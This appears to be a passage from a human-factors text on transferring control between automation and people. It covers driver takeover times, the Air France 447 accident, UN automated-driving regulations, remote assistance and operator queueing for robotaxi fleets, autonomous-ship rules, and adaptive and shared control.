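The slowest driver took about 26 seconds to take back control, during which a car at 130 km/h would cover 930 metres. The driver may not have needed that long, because someone under no pressure may finish a paragraph or adjust the seat first. Experiments with urgent takeovers do not show that three seconds is enough either, because people hurry when a collision is close. Gold and colleagues compared warnings of five and seven seconds in a 2013 simulator experiment. Drivers with the shorter warning decided sooner but generally drove worse afterwards.

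The comparison between urgent and self-paced transfers draws on separate experiments with different roads, tasks and definitions of a response, but it still supports designing for the two cases differently. A car can use its map to predict an upcoming exit and give the driver a minute or more to put things away and look around. If a sensor fails, the car may have only seconds to warn the driver, so it has to keep driving, or stop, without relying on them.

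### Why first touch is a poor measure

Many experiments stop timing when the driver touches the wheel, because a sensor can record that moment precisely. But a driver can grab the wheel by reflex when an alarm sounds, before understanding the situation. In the six-stage account, a driver can physically reach stage five while still mentally at stage three.

In *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation* (Vogelpohl and colleagues, 2018), 90% of highly distracted drivers had looked at the road within three to four seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within six to seven, and had switched off the automation within seven to eight. The same share took 12 to 15 seconds to look at the mirrors and the speed display.

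At 130 km/h, a driver who takes the wheel seven seconds after a takeover request but first checks a mirror after 15 seconds travels 289 metres in between. At roadworks, this driver could steer into the path of a faster car, yet a test that measures only when the driver first touches the wheel would record a prompt takeover.

*Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation handed back control. Small corrections within a lane may do no harm during that time, but a test should continue well past the driver's first response. Useful measures include the first glance at the mirrors, the closest approach to another vehicle, the hardest braking and how far the car wanders in its lane.

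### Air France flight 447

Pilots can also take the controls immediately without understanding the situation. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also changed to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

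One of the two co-pilots announced almost immediately that he had the controls. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. According to the 2012 report by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, the aircraft left its safe flight envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

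The takeover was excellent if judged only by how quickly the crew first touched the controls. They noticed and acted within seconds, but never understood what was happening. Although they had no warning, they did have time afterwards, unlike the driver at the roadworks, because the aircraft was in stable cruise with nothing in its path. Holding a suitable pitch and engine thrust, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required, would have given them minutes to work out what had failed.

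The interface made this harder in at least three ways. The computers had detected the disagreement between the speeds, but no display clearly showed it to the crew. The flight directors disappeared and returned several times, and sometimes indicated that the nose should go up. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system treated such readings as invalid. Later in the descent, raising the nose could therefore silence the warning, and lowering the nose, the right response, could bring it back.

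Training also contributed. The BEA found that the co-pilots had not practised flying by hand or dealing with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Bainbridge had described this loss of skill in 1983.

An engineer could defend the disconnection, because an autopilot that needs airspeed should not continue with unreliable readings. But pitch and thrust do not depend on the airspeed probes, so a fallback could have held both steady until the crew confirmed that they were ready. Even without a fallback, the display could have shown what had failed, what still worked and what to do first, for example "Airspeed unreliable: hold pitch and thrust". When a crew is surprised, a safe first action is more useful than a complete diagnosis because it leaves them time to make one.

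### Predicting readiness

If a car could predict how long its driver would need to take over, it could warn a slow driver earlier or reduce speed in advance. Researchers have tried to infer this time from gaze, heart rate, sweating and brain activity, but the road ahead may matter more than any of these.

Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, tested drivers in a simulator with two kinds of hazard, a moving pedestrian and a stationary crash. Each driver faced both hazards with no other task, during a conversation, and during a memory task. The researchers recorded control of the car, self-rated workload, heart rate variability, electrical activity of the skin, and blood oxygen at the front of the brain.

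The type of hazard affected the takeover most. Responses to the crash were faster and less variable than responses to the pedestrian. The extra tasks had smaller effects on control of the car, and the physiological measures showed no consistent pattern across tasks.

A longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse, since the driver may have to wait for a pedestrian to finish crossing. The two tasks occupied drivers' minds but left their eyes free, so the experiment does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that visual tasks and handheld devices slow drivers down. It does suggest that a readiness score based only on the driver will leave out much of what determines the outcome, because a driver who is ready to brake behind a queue may not be ready to judge which way a pedestrian will walk.

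Azimi and colleagues also cite work by Liang and colleagues in which drivers rated how demanding a takeover seemed and how capable they felt of handling it. Drivers who felt they had less capacity to spare took longer to take over. A car could prompt drivers for these ratings before a planned exit, but not during an emergency.

Another approach is to keep the person on standby partly informed, so that they have less to understand when asked to take over. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) used vibration because a film or game already occupies the eyes and ears. The study first tested how well people could tell vibration patterns apart. In the main experiment, participants played Fruit Ninja in a simulated SAE Level 4 car, and some of them received vibration patterns that conveyed road and traffic conditions.

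Participants who received the vibrations answered more questions about the situation correctly, did about as well at the game and did not find the vibrations disruptive. They also looked up at the road less often. This could be a benefit, because they could follow events without interrupting the game, or a risk, because they would miss anything that had no vibration pattern. The experiment tested awareness rather than driving after a takeover, so how many seconds the cues would save is still uncertain.

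Vibrations that convey traffic information must not feel like a request to take over. Pandey notes that takeover requests usually signal to several senses at once, and reviews two experiments in which purely visual requests performed worst. A designer could therefore use vibration alone for background information, and combine light, sound and vibration for a request. The combined signal would help with the first stage, noticing, and the background vibrations would help with the third, understanding.

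### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, calls a takeover request a transition demand. For a planned event, such as reaching a motorway exit past which the car cannot continue in automated mode, the car must start the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, it must start the demand on detecting the event. It must also start one if the driver leaves the seat or unfastens the seat belt.

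The demand that the driver take over must include a visual signal and either sound or vibration, and it must become more intense within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand started before beginning the manoeuvre, unless it has a severe failure. The deceleration should normally not exceed 4 m/s².

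| Time since the demand began | What happens if the driver does nothing | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Demand starts | 0 metres |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Demand becomes more intense | 144 metres |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Car starts to slow down | 361 metres |
| About 19 seconds | Car has stopped, after braking at 4 m/s² | 524 metres |

For a planned event at 130 km/h, the car must therefore start the demand at least 524 metres before it. Under the regulation's original speed limit of 60 km/h, the same sequence takes about 201 metres. Raising the limit made the car much more dependent on maps and other information from beyond the range of its sensors.

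Ten seconds would be enough for most of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, but not for the slowest. The regulation meets the time-budget condition by providing the manoeuvre as a fallback for these drivers. The slow driver in the earlier table would take control after 12.5 seconds, when the car had already braked to 94 km/h. The interface therefore has to show that the car is stopping and let the driver take over smoothly during the manoeuvre.

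Under the regulation, a driver can deliberately override the system by steering, but if they only take hold of the wheel in response to a demand to take over, the system must also confirm that they are attentive before it deactivates. It judges this mainly from whether the driver's gaze or head is directed at the road, the mirrors or the driving task. This excludes someone who takes the wheel while still watching a film, although a gaze check cannot confirm that the driver understands the situation.

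Part 1 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), also includes a deadline for takeover. It defines a transition demand as a demand that the person in charge take control by the end of a "transition period", which begins when the vehicle communicates the demand. A countdown would match this definition better than a flashing wheel alone.

### The global rules of June 2026

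Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on certain roads. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving in general, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules have two versions because countries approve vehicles in different ways. One, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, such as Japan and EU members. The other, a global technical regulation, is a template that other countries, including the United States and China, can adopt through their own laws.

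Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The six-month objection period began with a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, so the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries object.

Both versions separate features that need a fallback user, labelled ADSF-1, from features that do not, labelled ADSF-2. As with SAE's levels, the label describes the feature, not the whole car. One car could have an ADSF-1 feature for the motorway and an ADSF-2 feature for parking. Its interface must make clear which is active, because the person can fall asleep only when it is the ADSF-2 feature.

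According to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, the UN text requires a fallback user to be inside the vehicle, which rules out the remote fallback user that SAE's definitions allow. The user must also be correctly seated, able to take over and in contact with the steering control before deactivation is complete. A subparagraph recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the user must be looking at the area relevant to the driving task. Like Regulation 157, the new rules combine touch with other evidence. Requiring contact before the automation switches off also prevents a gap in which nobody is steering.

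A user's attempt to switch on a feature can also fail. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a clause from the draft technical regulation that requires immediate feedback on whether the attempt succeeded. Without this feedback, a driver might miss the failure and start watching a film while nobody is driving the car.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) cites disabling the manual controls during automated driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse. This makes sense in a driverless taxi, where a passenger might grab the wheel. In a car with a fallback user, the controls have to stay active so that the person can take over, but the system has to ignore an accidental knock.

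If the feature has no fallback user, or the fallback user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the expected end state as a complete stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. The car might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space. According to the guidance, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it must do so or the exact end state.

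"Mitigated" is more accurate than "minimum", because a car stopped in a motorway lane may still be in considerable danger. The four end states differ greatly in risk, and an ADSF-2 feature should not be held to a lower standard than an ADSF-1 feature. SAE raised this point in a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), which states that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their operational design domain.

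A handover can also be the right response when the automation has correctly identified the situation. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let an ADSF-1 feature hand control to the fallback user when a road-safety agent gives instructions. If a police officer waves traffic across a solid line, the car could slow down and request a takeover. The display would need to alert the driver to the officer, because a driver who looks up and sees only an open lane may drive straight on.

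The new rules leave more to the manufacturer than Regulation 157 does. Sidley reports that the draft technical regulation sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case for an authority to examine. This could produce better warning times than a single ten-second rule, because the time people need depends on what they are doing. In its definition *Fallback user* (2023), the British standards body BSI already expects the person to respond within a time appropriate to the permitted activities. A manufacturer that allows laptops on people's knees should therefore have to show that people can put them away and take over in time.

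The disadvantage is that two cars may allow the same activity but give different amounts of warning, and a driver who rents one after owning the other will not know. A fixed minimum warning time, with a duty to justify longer times for more absorbing activities, would prevent the worst cases. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, makes the related demand that the fallback user's role be transparent and consistent across the different sets of rules.

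Investigators will need good records to find out whether the warnings work. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment proposed in May 2026, which specified that a car should store images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If a car crashes at the end of a ten-second takeover, those images would miss the first three seconds, when the driver should have noticed the request and looked up. The time of the request would have to come from other data.

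The rules for users may still change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group has assigned experts to a second phase of work that includes user interactions, with proposed amendments due by the end of October 2027 and a final milestone a year later.

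## Overseeing several machines from a distance

A person in an operations centre may serve dozens of vehicles and can't see the surroundings of any of them directly, whereas a driver who takes over from automation sits in the car and has only that one to think about. The interface a remote operator needs depends on whether they drive the vehicle or only advise it.

### Remote driving and remote advice

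A remote driver steers and brakes in real time. A remote adviser, like the helper in the earlier example of the broken-down lorry, only answers questions or suggests a path while the machine keeps control. SAE calls the adviser's role remote assistance.

Delay matters far more in remote driving than in remote advice. If the picture takes 250 milliseconds to reach the operator and the command takes as long to return, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time, before counting the operator's reaction time. A remote driver who corrects a drift sees no result at first and may correct again, which can make the car swing from side to side. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It reports no known research or federal standard that sets a limit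 for remote advice. An adviser's answer can arrive several seconds late without harm if the car is waiting somewhere safe and checks the answer against current conditions before it moves.

The other needs follow from the two tasks in a similar way.

| | Remote driving | Remote advice |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Continuous wide view, including the sides and rear, smooth enough to judge speed | Clear view of whatever the machine is asking about; a still image or short replay may be enough |
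| Delay | Short and steady, always on display, with a speed limit that falls as delay grows | A few seconds at most while the machine waits; the age of the picture on display |
| Map | Exact position in the lane and the path the vehicle will follow before the next command arrives | Route, closures, nearby vehicles of the same fleet and the paths the machine could take |
| History | Recent commands and any faults in steering, brakes or sensors | What the machine asked, what it has tried, earlier advice and how long it has waited |

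Neither a remote driver nor an adviser feels the vehicle move. A driver in the seat can feel the tyres slip, hear a siren before the ambulance comes into view, and lean over to look past a lorry. Designers can replace some of this with microphones or a wheel-slip indicator if they decide that the operator needs it. Zoox, which runs robotaxis in the United States, says its advisers can see and hear what the vehicle does, while Motional gives its advisers the outside cameras and sensors but no sound from the cabin.

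### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can oversee effectively. The usual estimate, from robotics research in the early 2000s, depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working again. The formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose an inspection robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. During those 9 minutes, the operator can help nine other robots, so the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10.

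This estimate assumes that the robots take turns perfectly. The operator is busy every minute of the shift, no two robots ever need help at once, and the operator understands each robot's situation as soon as its picture appears. Mary Cummings and colleagues corrected the formula by adding the time a machine spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

A machine may wait because the operator is helping another one, has not noticed the problem or is still working out what has happened. If each interaction involves 2 minutes of waiting, the fan-out falls to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4. The operator can oversee fewer than half as many robots as before, even though the robots are just as capable and the help itself still takes a minute.

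The correction works best when the operator spends the extra two minutes working out the situation, because no other robot gets help during that time. It is too pessimistic when a robot is waiting its turn, because the operator is doing useful work on another robot. The length of that wait also depends on the number of robots, which is what the formula is supposed to calculate, so a designer who wants to predict waiting times needs a model of the queue.

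### The help desk as a queue

Suppose a company has 100 driverless cars on the road, and each sends a request for advice once an hour on average. A request takes an average of 2 minutes to answer, and five operators share the work. The requests take 200 minutes of work an hour, and the operators have 300 minutes available, so they are busy two-thirds of the time.

If requests arrive independently and their lengths vary randomly, a standard result from telephone engineering, the Erlang C formula, gives the chance that a car has to wait. Let *c* be the number of operators and *a* the average number of requests in progress, here 100 × 2/60 ≈ 3.33. Then

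chance of waiting = *B* / (*S* + *B*),

where *B* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*), and *S* is the sum of *a*^*k* / *k*! for *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. With five operators, *B* is about 10.3 and *S* about 21.2, so about a third of requests have to wait. The mean wait over all requests is the chance of waiting × 2 minutes / (*c* − *a*), or about 24 seconds.

The original fan-out formula would allow each operator 60/2 + 1 = 31 of these cars, or 155 for the five, but it leaves out the time requests spend waiting in the queue. At 100 cars, one request in seven waits longer than a minute, even though operators still have a third of their time free.

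Small changes in how long operators take have a large effect:

| Average time per request | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 13% | 5 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 33% | 24 seconds |
| 2.5 minutes | 62% | 112 seconds |
| 3 minutes | All, eventually | Grows without limit in this model |

If an interface made operators take 30 seconds longer to find the right camera, cars would wait almost five times as long on average.

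The model also assumes that requests from different cars are independent. A power cut, a flood or a faulty map update can make many cars request help at the same moment. If 60 cars do so, the five operators answer five immediately and another five every two minutes, so the last cars wait 22 minutes. Ten operators would cut this to 10 minutes. Reaching every car within 2 minutes would take 30 operators, who would be busy only 11% of the time on a normal day. Staffing for surges is expensive, so the interface and the vehicles have to handle most of the extra demand.

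### Triage, context and safe waiting

During a surge, operators should answer requests by urgency rather than in order of arrival. A car stopped on a level crossing has to come before one in a parking bay, even if its request arrived ten minutes later. The queue display therefore needs to rank requests by the danger to people and by how much traffic each vehicle is blocking. It should also group requests that have the same cause, just as control rooms suppress alarms that follow from a known fault. If 50 cars send requests about dark traffic lights, the operator can then answer them all with one decision.

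The right order can also depend on where the cars are. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, robotaxis stranded in San Francisco in December 2025 were blocking one another, so some had to move before others could. An operator who sees one car at a time may tell the wrong one to go. A shared map of all stopped vehicles would show which one to free first.

Operators should get the context as soon as a request opens, given the waiting times in the table. The screen should start with the machine's question and proposed action, beside the relevant camera view and a replay of the last few seconds. It should also show any earlier advice, because in a shared pool a car that sends two requests will probably reach two different operators, and the second won't know what the first one said.

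Finally, a vehicle has to be able to wait safely for the longest plausible time, which in this example is 22 minutes, rather than the average of 24 seconds. A car that stops in a junction before requesting help could be stuck there for that long. It should request help while it is still moving, if it can, and pull out of the traffic if no answer comes.

Stopping is not always the right thing for a machine to do while it waits for its operator. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) compared ways for a small autonomous vessel to behave between an alert and the operator's response. The study used 40 harbour scenes with hazards such as a fire or a diver's flag, and asked people which moves were acceptable. Holding position was acceptable in 45% of the scenes, while a model that interprets images and text chose an acceptable move in 68%. The scenes came from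 a single harbour and some of the hazards were computer-edited, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

### How companies support driverless vehicles

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how people assist their driverless vehicles from a distance. All seven have staff who advise the vehicles remotely. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, wrote that its remote staff can't steer or brake the lorries, and that a lorry that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

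Only Tesla lets operators drive, which its letter describes as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. With a half-second delay, a car at 10 mph travels 2.2 metres before the operator's response to a picture takes effect. The speed limit keeps the error small, but it can still cause harm in a crowded street.

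Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, says it doesn't use remote drivers, but it has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February, nobody had used it outside training. The person using it needs much of what a remote driver needs, including a current view of the shoulder and of the traffic behind.

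Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 advisers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. Advisers answer a request, typically within seconds, and return to the pool. They do not watch particular cars, so the ratio of cars to advisers is not a fan-out in the usual sense. Some of the 3,000 cars will also be parked or charging.

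The ratio is also a poor measure of how busy the advisers are without the number of requests. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds. If each of the 43 cars sends one request an hour, the adviser is busy 36% of the time. At three requests an hour per car, there is more work than the adviser can do. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles get help. Waymo did say that its cars resolve a vast majority of requests before anyone answers, which suggests that the interface must also promptly withdraw requests that no longer matter.

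In a rare disclosure of what these requests concern, Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. This shift shows that the kinds of request change as the automation improves, so an interface built mainly for getting around parked lorries would soon suit few of them. Because the figures are shares, they do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

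To limit queueing, Zoox monitors how busy its advisers are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Reducing the number of cars limits new requests before the queue gets long, but it doesn't help cars that are already stuck.

The companies all say their vehicles reject unsafe advice. This is credible when the advice would drive the car into something its sensors can detect, but less convincing when the advice concerns what the car was unsure about. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote adviser. When a wrong answer could hurt someone, the interface could have the adviser mark the evidence, such as the stop sign or its absence, or it could send the question to a second person.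 Both steps take time, so they should be used only for such questions.

An adviser who only answers requests also can't help a car that doesn't recognise it has a problem. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo suspended interstate driving nationwide and issued a recall covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic. A human adviser can easily interpret a police officer's gestures, but only if the car requests help or somebody else notices the problem.

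Senator Markey has asked the US road-safety regulator to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an adviser to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

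According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made a total of 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer.

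That figure overstates the problem with the help desk, because it includes cars held up by congestion and other drivers. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the rest, which fits the figure of more than 60 that city officials gave at a hearing in March. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars was also shown at the hearing.

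Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The timeline mostly supports him. Each car reasonably requested confirmation before entering a dark junction, and the trouble arose because hundreds of cars did so while the company kept the service running. But the cars' software made them stop and wait for confirmation, so the two kinds of failure are not fully separate. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Cummings, whose correction to the fan-out formula deals with such waits, said the outage showed a need to regulate remote operation.

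Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask for help less often. Marking the area answers many requests at once, which is the solution needed in the queueing example, and probably helps more than doubling the staff would. However, one mistaken instruction could also reach hundreds of cars. The operator should see which vehicles an instruction will affect before sending it, and be able to cancel it quickly.

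The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car that has lost its connection cannot receive advice or messages sent to the fleet, so it must be able to leave the junction without them.

Emergency crews may find it harder in future to move stranded cars themselves. Waymo knows of two cars that crews moved that day. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that in July 2026 US regulators cleared Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles without a steering wheel. A firefighter can't get in and drive such a vehicle away, so its maker needs to provide another way to move it, such as slow remote driving or a control that crews can use from outside.

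### Experiments with vehicles and ships

There is little direct evidence on how well people oversee several machines at once. Christensen and colleagues cite a controlled study in which operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. Whether operators had 20 or 60 seconds to respond also affected how well they took over. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one person can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

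In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 students and research staff monitor a self-driving car in some simulator trials and a drone in others. After a warning sound, up to three other vehicles approached from different directions, and participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. They used camera views, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each hazard, or both. They then rated their own awareness and workload.

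| Information | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Awareness was higher with the vest, and workload did not differ significantly among the three interfaces. Monitoring the drone was harder, but the type of vehicle may not be the cause. The drone scenario also had more possible hazard positions, with 14 at three heights compared with eight on the ground.

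The result supports vibration as a way to direct an operator's attention. It does not show how many vehicles a person can oversee, because each trial had only one. The awareness ratings may also reflect confidence, and the paper does not analyse whether participants reported the hazards correctly. Participants with blank screens rated their awareness higher than those with cameras, although all their information about the scene must have come from the vest. The vest signalled every hazard in the simulator, but in real use it could signal only those that the automation had detected.

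Christensen and colleagues tested a handover of control from ship to shore with a five-metre research vessel in a Norwegian harbour. None of the five participants had driven remotely before, and three had never driven a boat. The researchers asked them to imagine being responsible for several autonomous ferries. When the vessel came near a buoy with a diver's flag, the researchers triggered an alert by hand. An image-and-text model took about 30 seconds to choose a cautious move, which the vessel began to carry out. The participant then sat down at the control station, took over with a joystick and steered to the nearest dock.

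All five did this safely, but they had trouble with the interface. One screen showed the camera view, the alert and the model's explanation, and another showed the map. People who watched the camera missed the vessel's predicted path and the time since detection, which were on the map. They found the explanation too long to read when they had to act, and several were unsure when the vessel had first detected the problem. They asked to see the path in the camera view. Christensen and colleagues also recommend always showing who has control, putting short text beside the object it describes, and using a map for the wider situation.

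These recommendations are plausible and easy to follow, and they match what operators need on arrival in the queueing example. But the study covered only one vessel and one hazard, and it did not compare the interface with another. The participants also knew an alert was coming. An operator busy with a second ferry would be less prepared.

### The IMO code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous and remotely operated ships, known as the MASS Code, which is not yet binding. In June 2025, the IMO's safety committee agreed on a timetable for adopting a voluntary version in May 2026 and a mandatory version by July 2030, after countries have gained experience with the voluntary one. The mandatory version is due to take effect in January 2032.

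Christensen and colleagues summarise a 2024 IMO draft, which may have changed since. The draft requires a ship's systems to detect whether the ship is still within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions it can handle. If the ship leaves that domain, it must enter a predefined fallback state and notify its crew and the remote operator. The operator must be able to override the automatic navigation at any time and take control immediately, and the automation must not change the voyage plan without approval.

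The operator's interface needs at least an alert, a clear display of the fallback state, an override that works at once and a way to approve a new plan. The right to override at any time is less useful when one operator is responsible for several ships, because they can take control of only one at a time. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments on inland vessels in which takeovers could last more than 20 seconds even in simple situations, and a survey suggesting several minutes for merchant ships. If two ships raise alerts at the same time, one has to stay safe in its fallback state until the operator has finished dealing with the other.

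## Changing the division of work during operation

A remote operator may have too little to do when handling one ship in open water and too much when handling two in a busy strait, so no fixed division of work suits both situations. A designer can let the division change during operation, but must then decide who changes it and on what evidence.

### Adaptive and adaptable automation

In adaptive automation, the system changes its own share of the work, while in adaptable automation the operator changes it, as when a driver switches on cruise control. Some designs mix the two, so that the system offers to take over a task and the operator accepts or declines.

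Adaptable automation is less likely to surprise operators, because they make the changes themselves. But it gives them another decision to make, often when they are busiest. An officer tracking six vessels may not have time to work out which task to hand over. Adaptive automation can help without a request, but it may do so at a bad moment.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues that compared adaptive and adaptable automation. Under high stress, people with adaptable automation worked more actively and felt more self-confident. Under low stress, neither kind had a clear advantage on the main task.

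### What triggers a change

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists five kinds of trigger for adaptive automation. The table applies them to a system that can take over routine radio messages from a ship's officer.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | The ship enters a port approach | Designers must have foreseen the event |
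| Operator's performance | The officer has missed two of the last four alerts | Acts only after performance has dropped |
| Physiological signs | The officer's heart rate variability falls | Signs differ between people and have many causes |
| Model of the operator | The software predicts overload with more than five vessels nearby | Treats every officer alike |
| Combination | Missed alerts and a high predicted workload | May act later, and is harder to explain |

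A performance trigger can identify the officer who needs help, but people may experience the help as a reprimand. Johnson reports that Sauer and colleagues found that performance triggers sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with event triggers or adaptable automation.

Triggers should also be able to reduce automation as well as increase it. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the operator's workload within a suitable range, so the automation should take on less of the work again when things are quiet. If the system only added help, the officer would have little to do after the strait.

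### The control loop and its model of the operator

Software engineers often build systems that adjust themselves around a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, add people to each step, using emergency-response drones as their example. Suppose one operator oversees several such drones:

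1. Monitor: the system collects data on the drones and their surroundings, and also on the operator's commands, workload and response times.
2. Analyse: it finds that the operator now takes nine seconds to answer an alert instead of four.
3. Plan: it decides to hold back low-priority alerts.
4. Execute: it makes the change and displays it to the operator.

All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge, which should hold the model of the operator along with the models of the drones and the mission. Monitoring updates the operator model, analysis compares it with a limit, and planning uses it to predict what the operator can take on. An error in the model can therefore affect every later decision.

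The operator can also question the analysis, change the plan or take manual control, which can leave the operator and the system with competing plans. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe the struggle between the 737 MAX pilots and MCAS as a "tug-of-war" that the aircraft was not designed to detect or resolve. A system that shares planning with a person needs to detect when their commands conflict, show the conflict and follow a known rule about whose command prevails.

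Pfister points out that people and machines also work at different speeds. The software may revise its plan several times while the operator is still reading the first version. The display therefore has to keep the drones' positions up to date but leave a proposed change unaltered long enough for the operator to judge it.

### When both act at once

In shared control, the person and the machine control the same movement at the same time. A common method is to blend their commands:

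u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_machine

The machine's share of control, *a*, ranges from 0 to 1. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes that switching control between the human and the machine is a special case in which *a* is always 0 or 1. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses a constant share of 0.5, chosen by rule of thumb.

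Blending works well when the two commands are similar. If the driver steers two degrees left and the machine four, the car steers three degrees left. Blending can fail badly when there are two good options and the driver and the machine choose different ones.

Suppose a crate 1.5 metres wide lies in the middle of a wide road, and the car is 1.9 metres wide. The centre of the car has to pass at least 1.7 metres to one side of the centre of the crate. The driver aims to pass 2 metres to the left, and the machine 2 metres to the right. Either path is safe. With equal shares, and counting left as negative, the blended path is

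0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 = 0,

so the car hits the middle of the crate. For any other share, the path is 4*a* − 2 metres from the centre. The car misses the crate only if *a* is below 0.075 or above 0.925, which means that one of them must have almost complete control.

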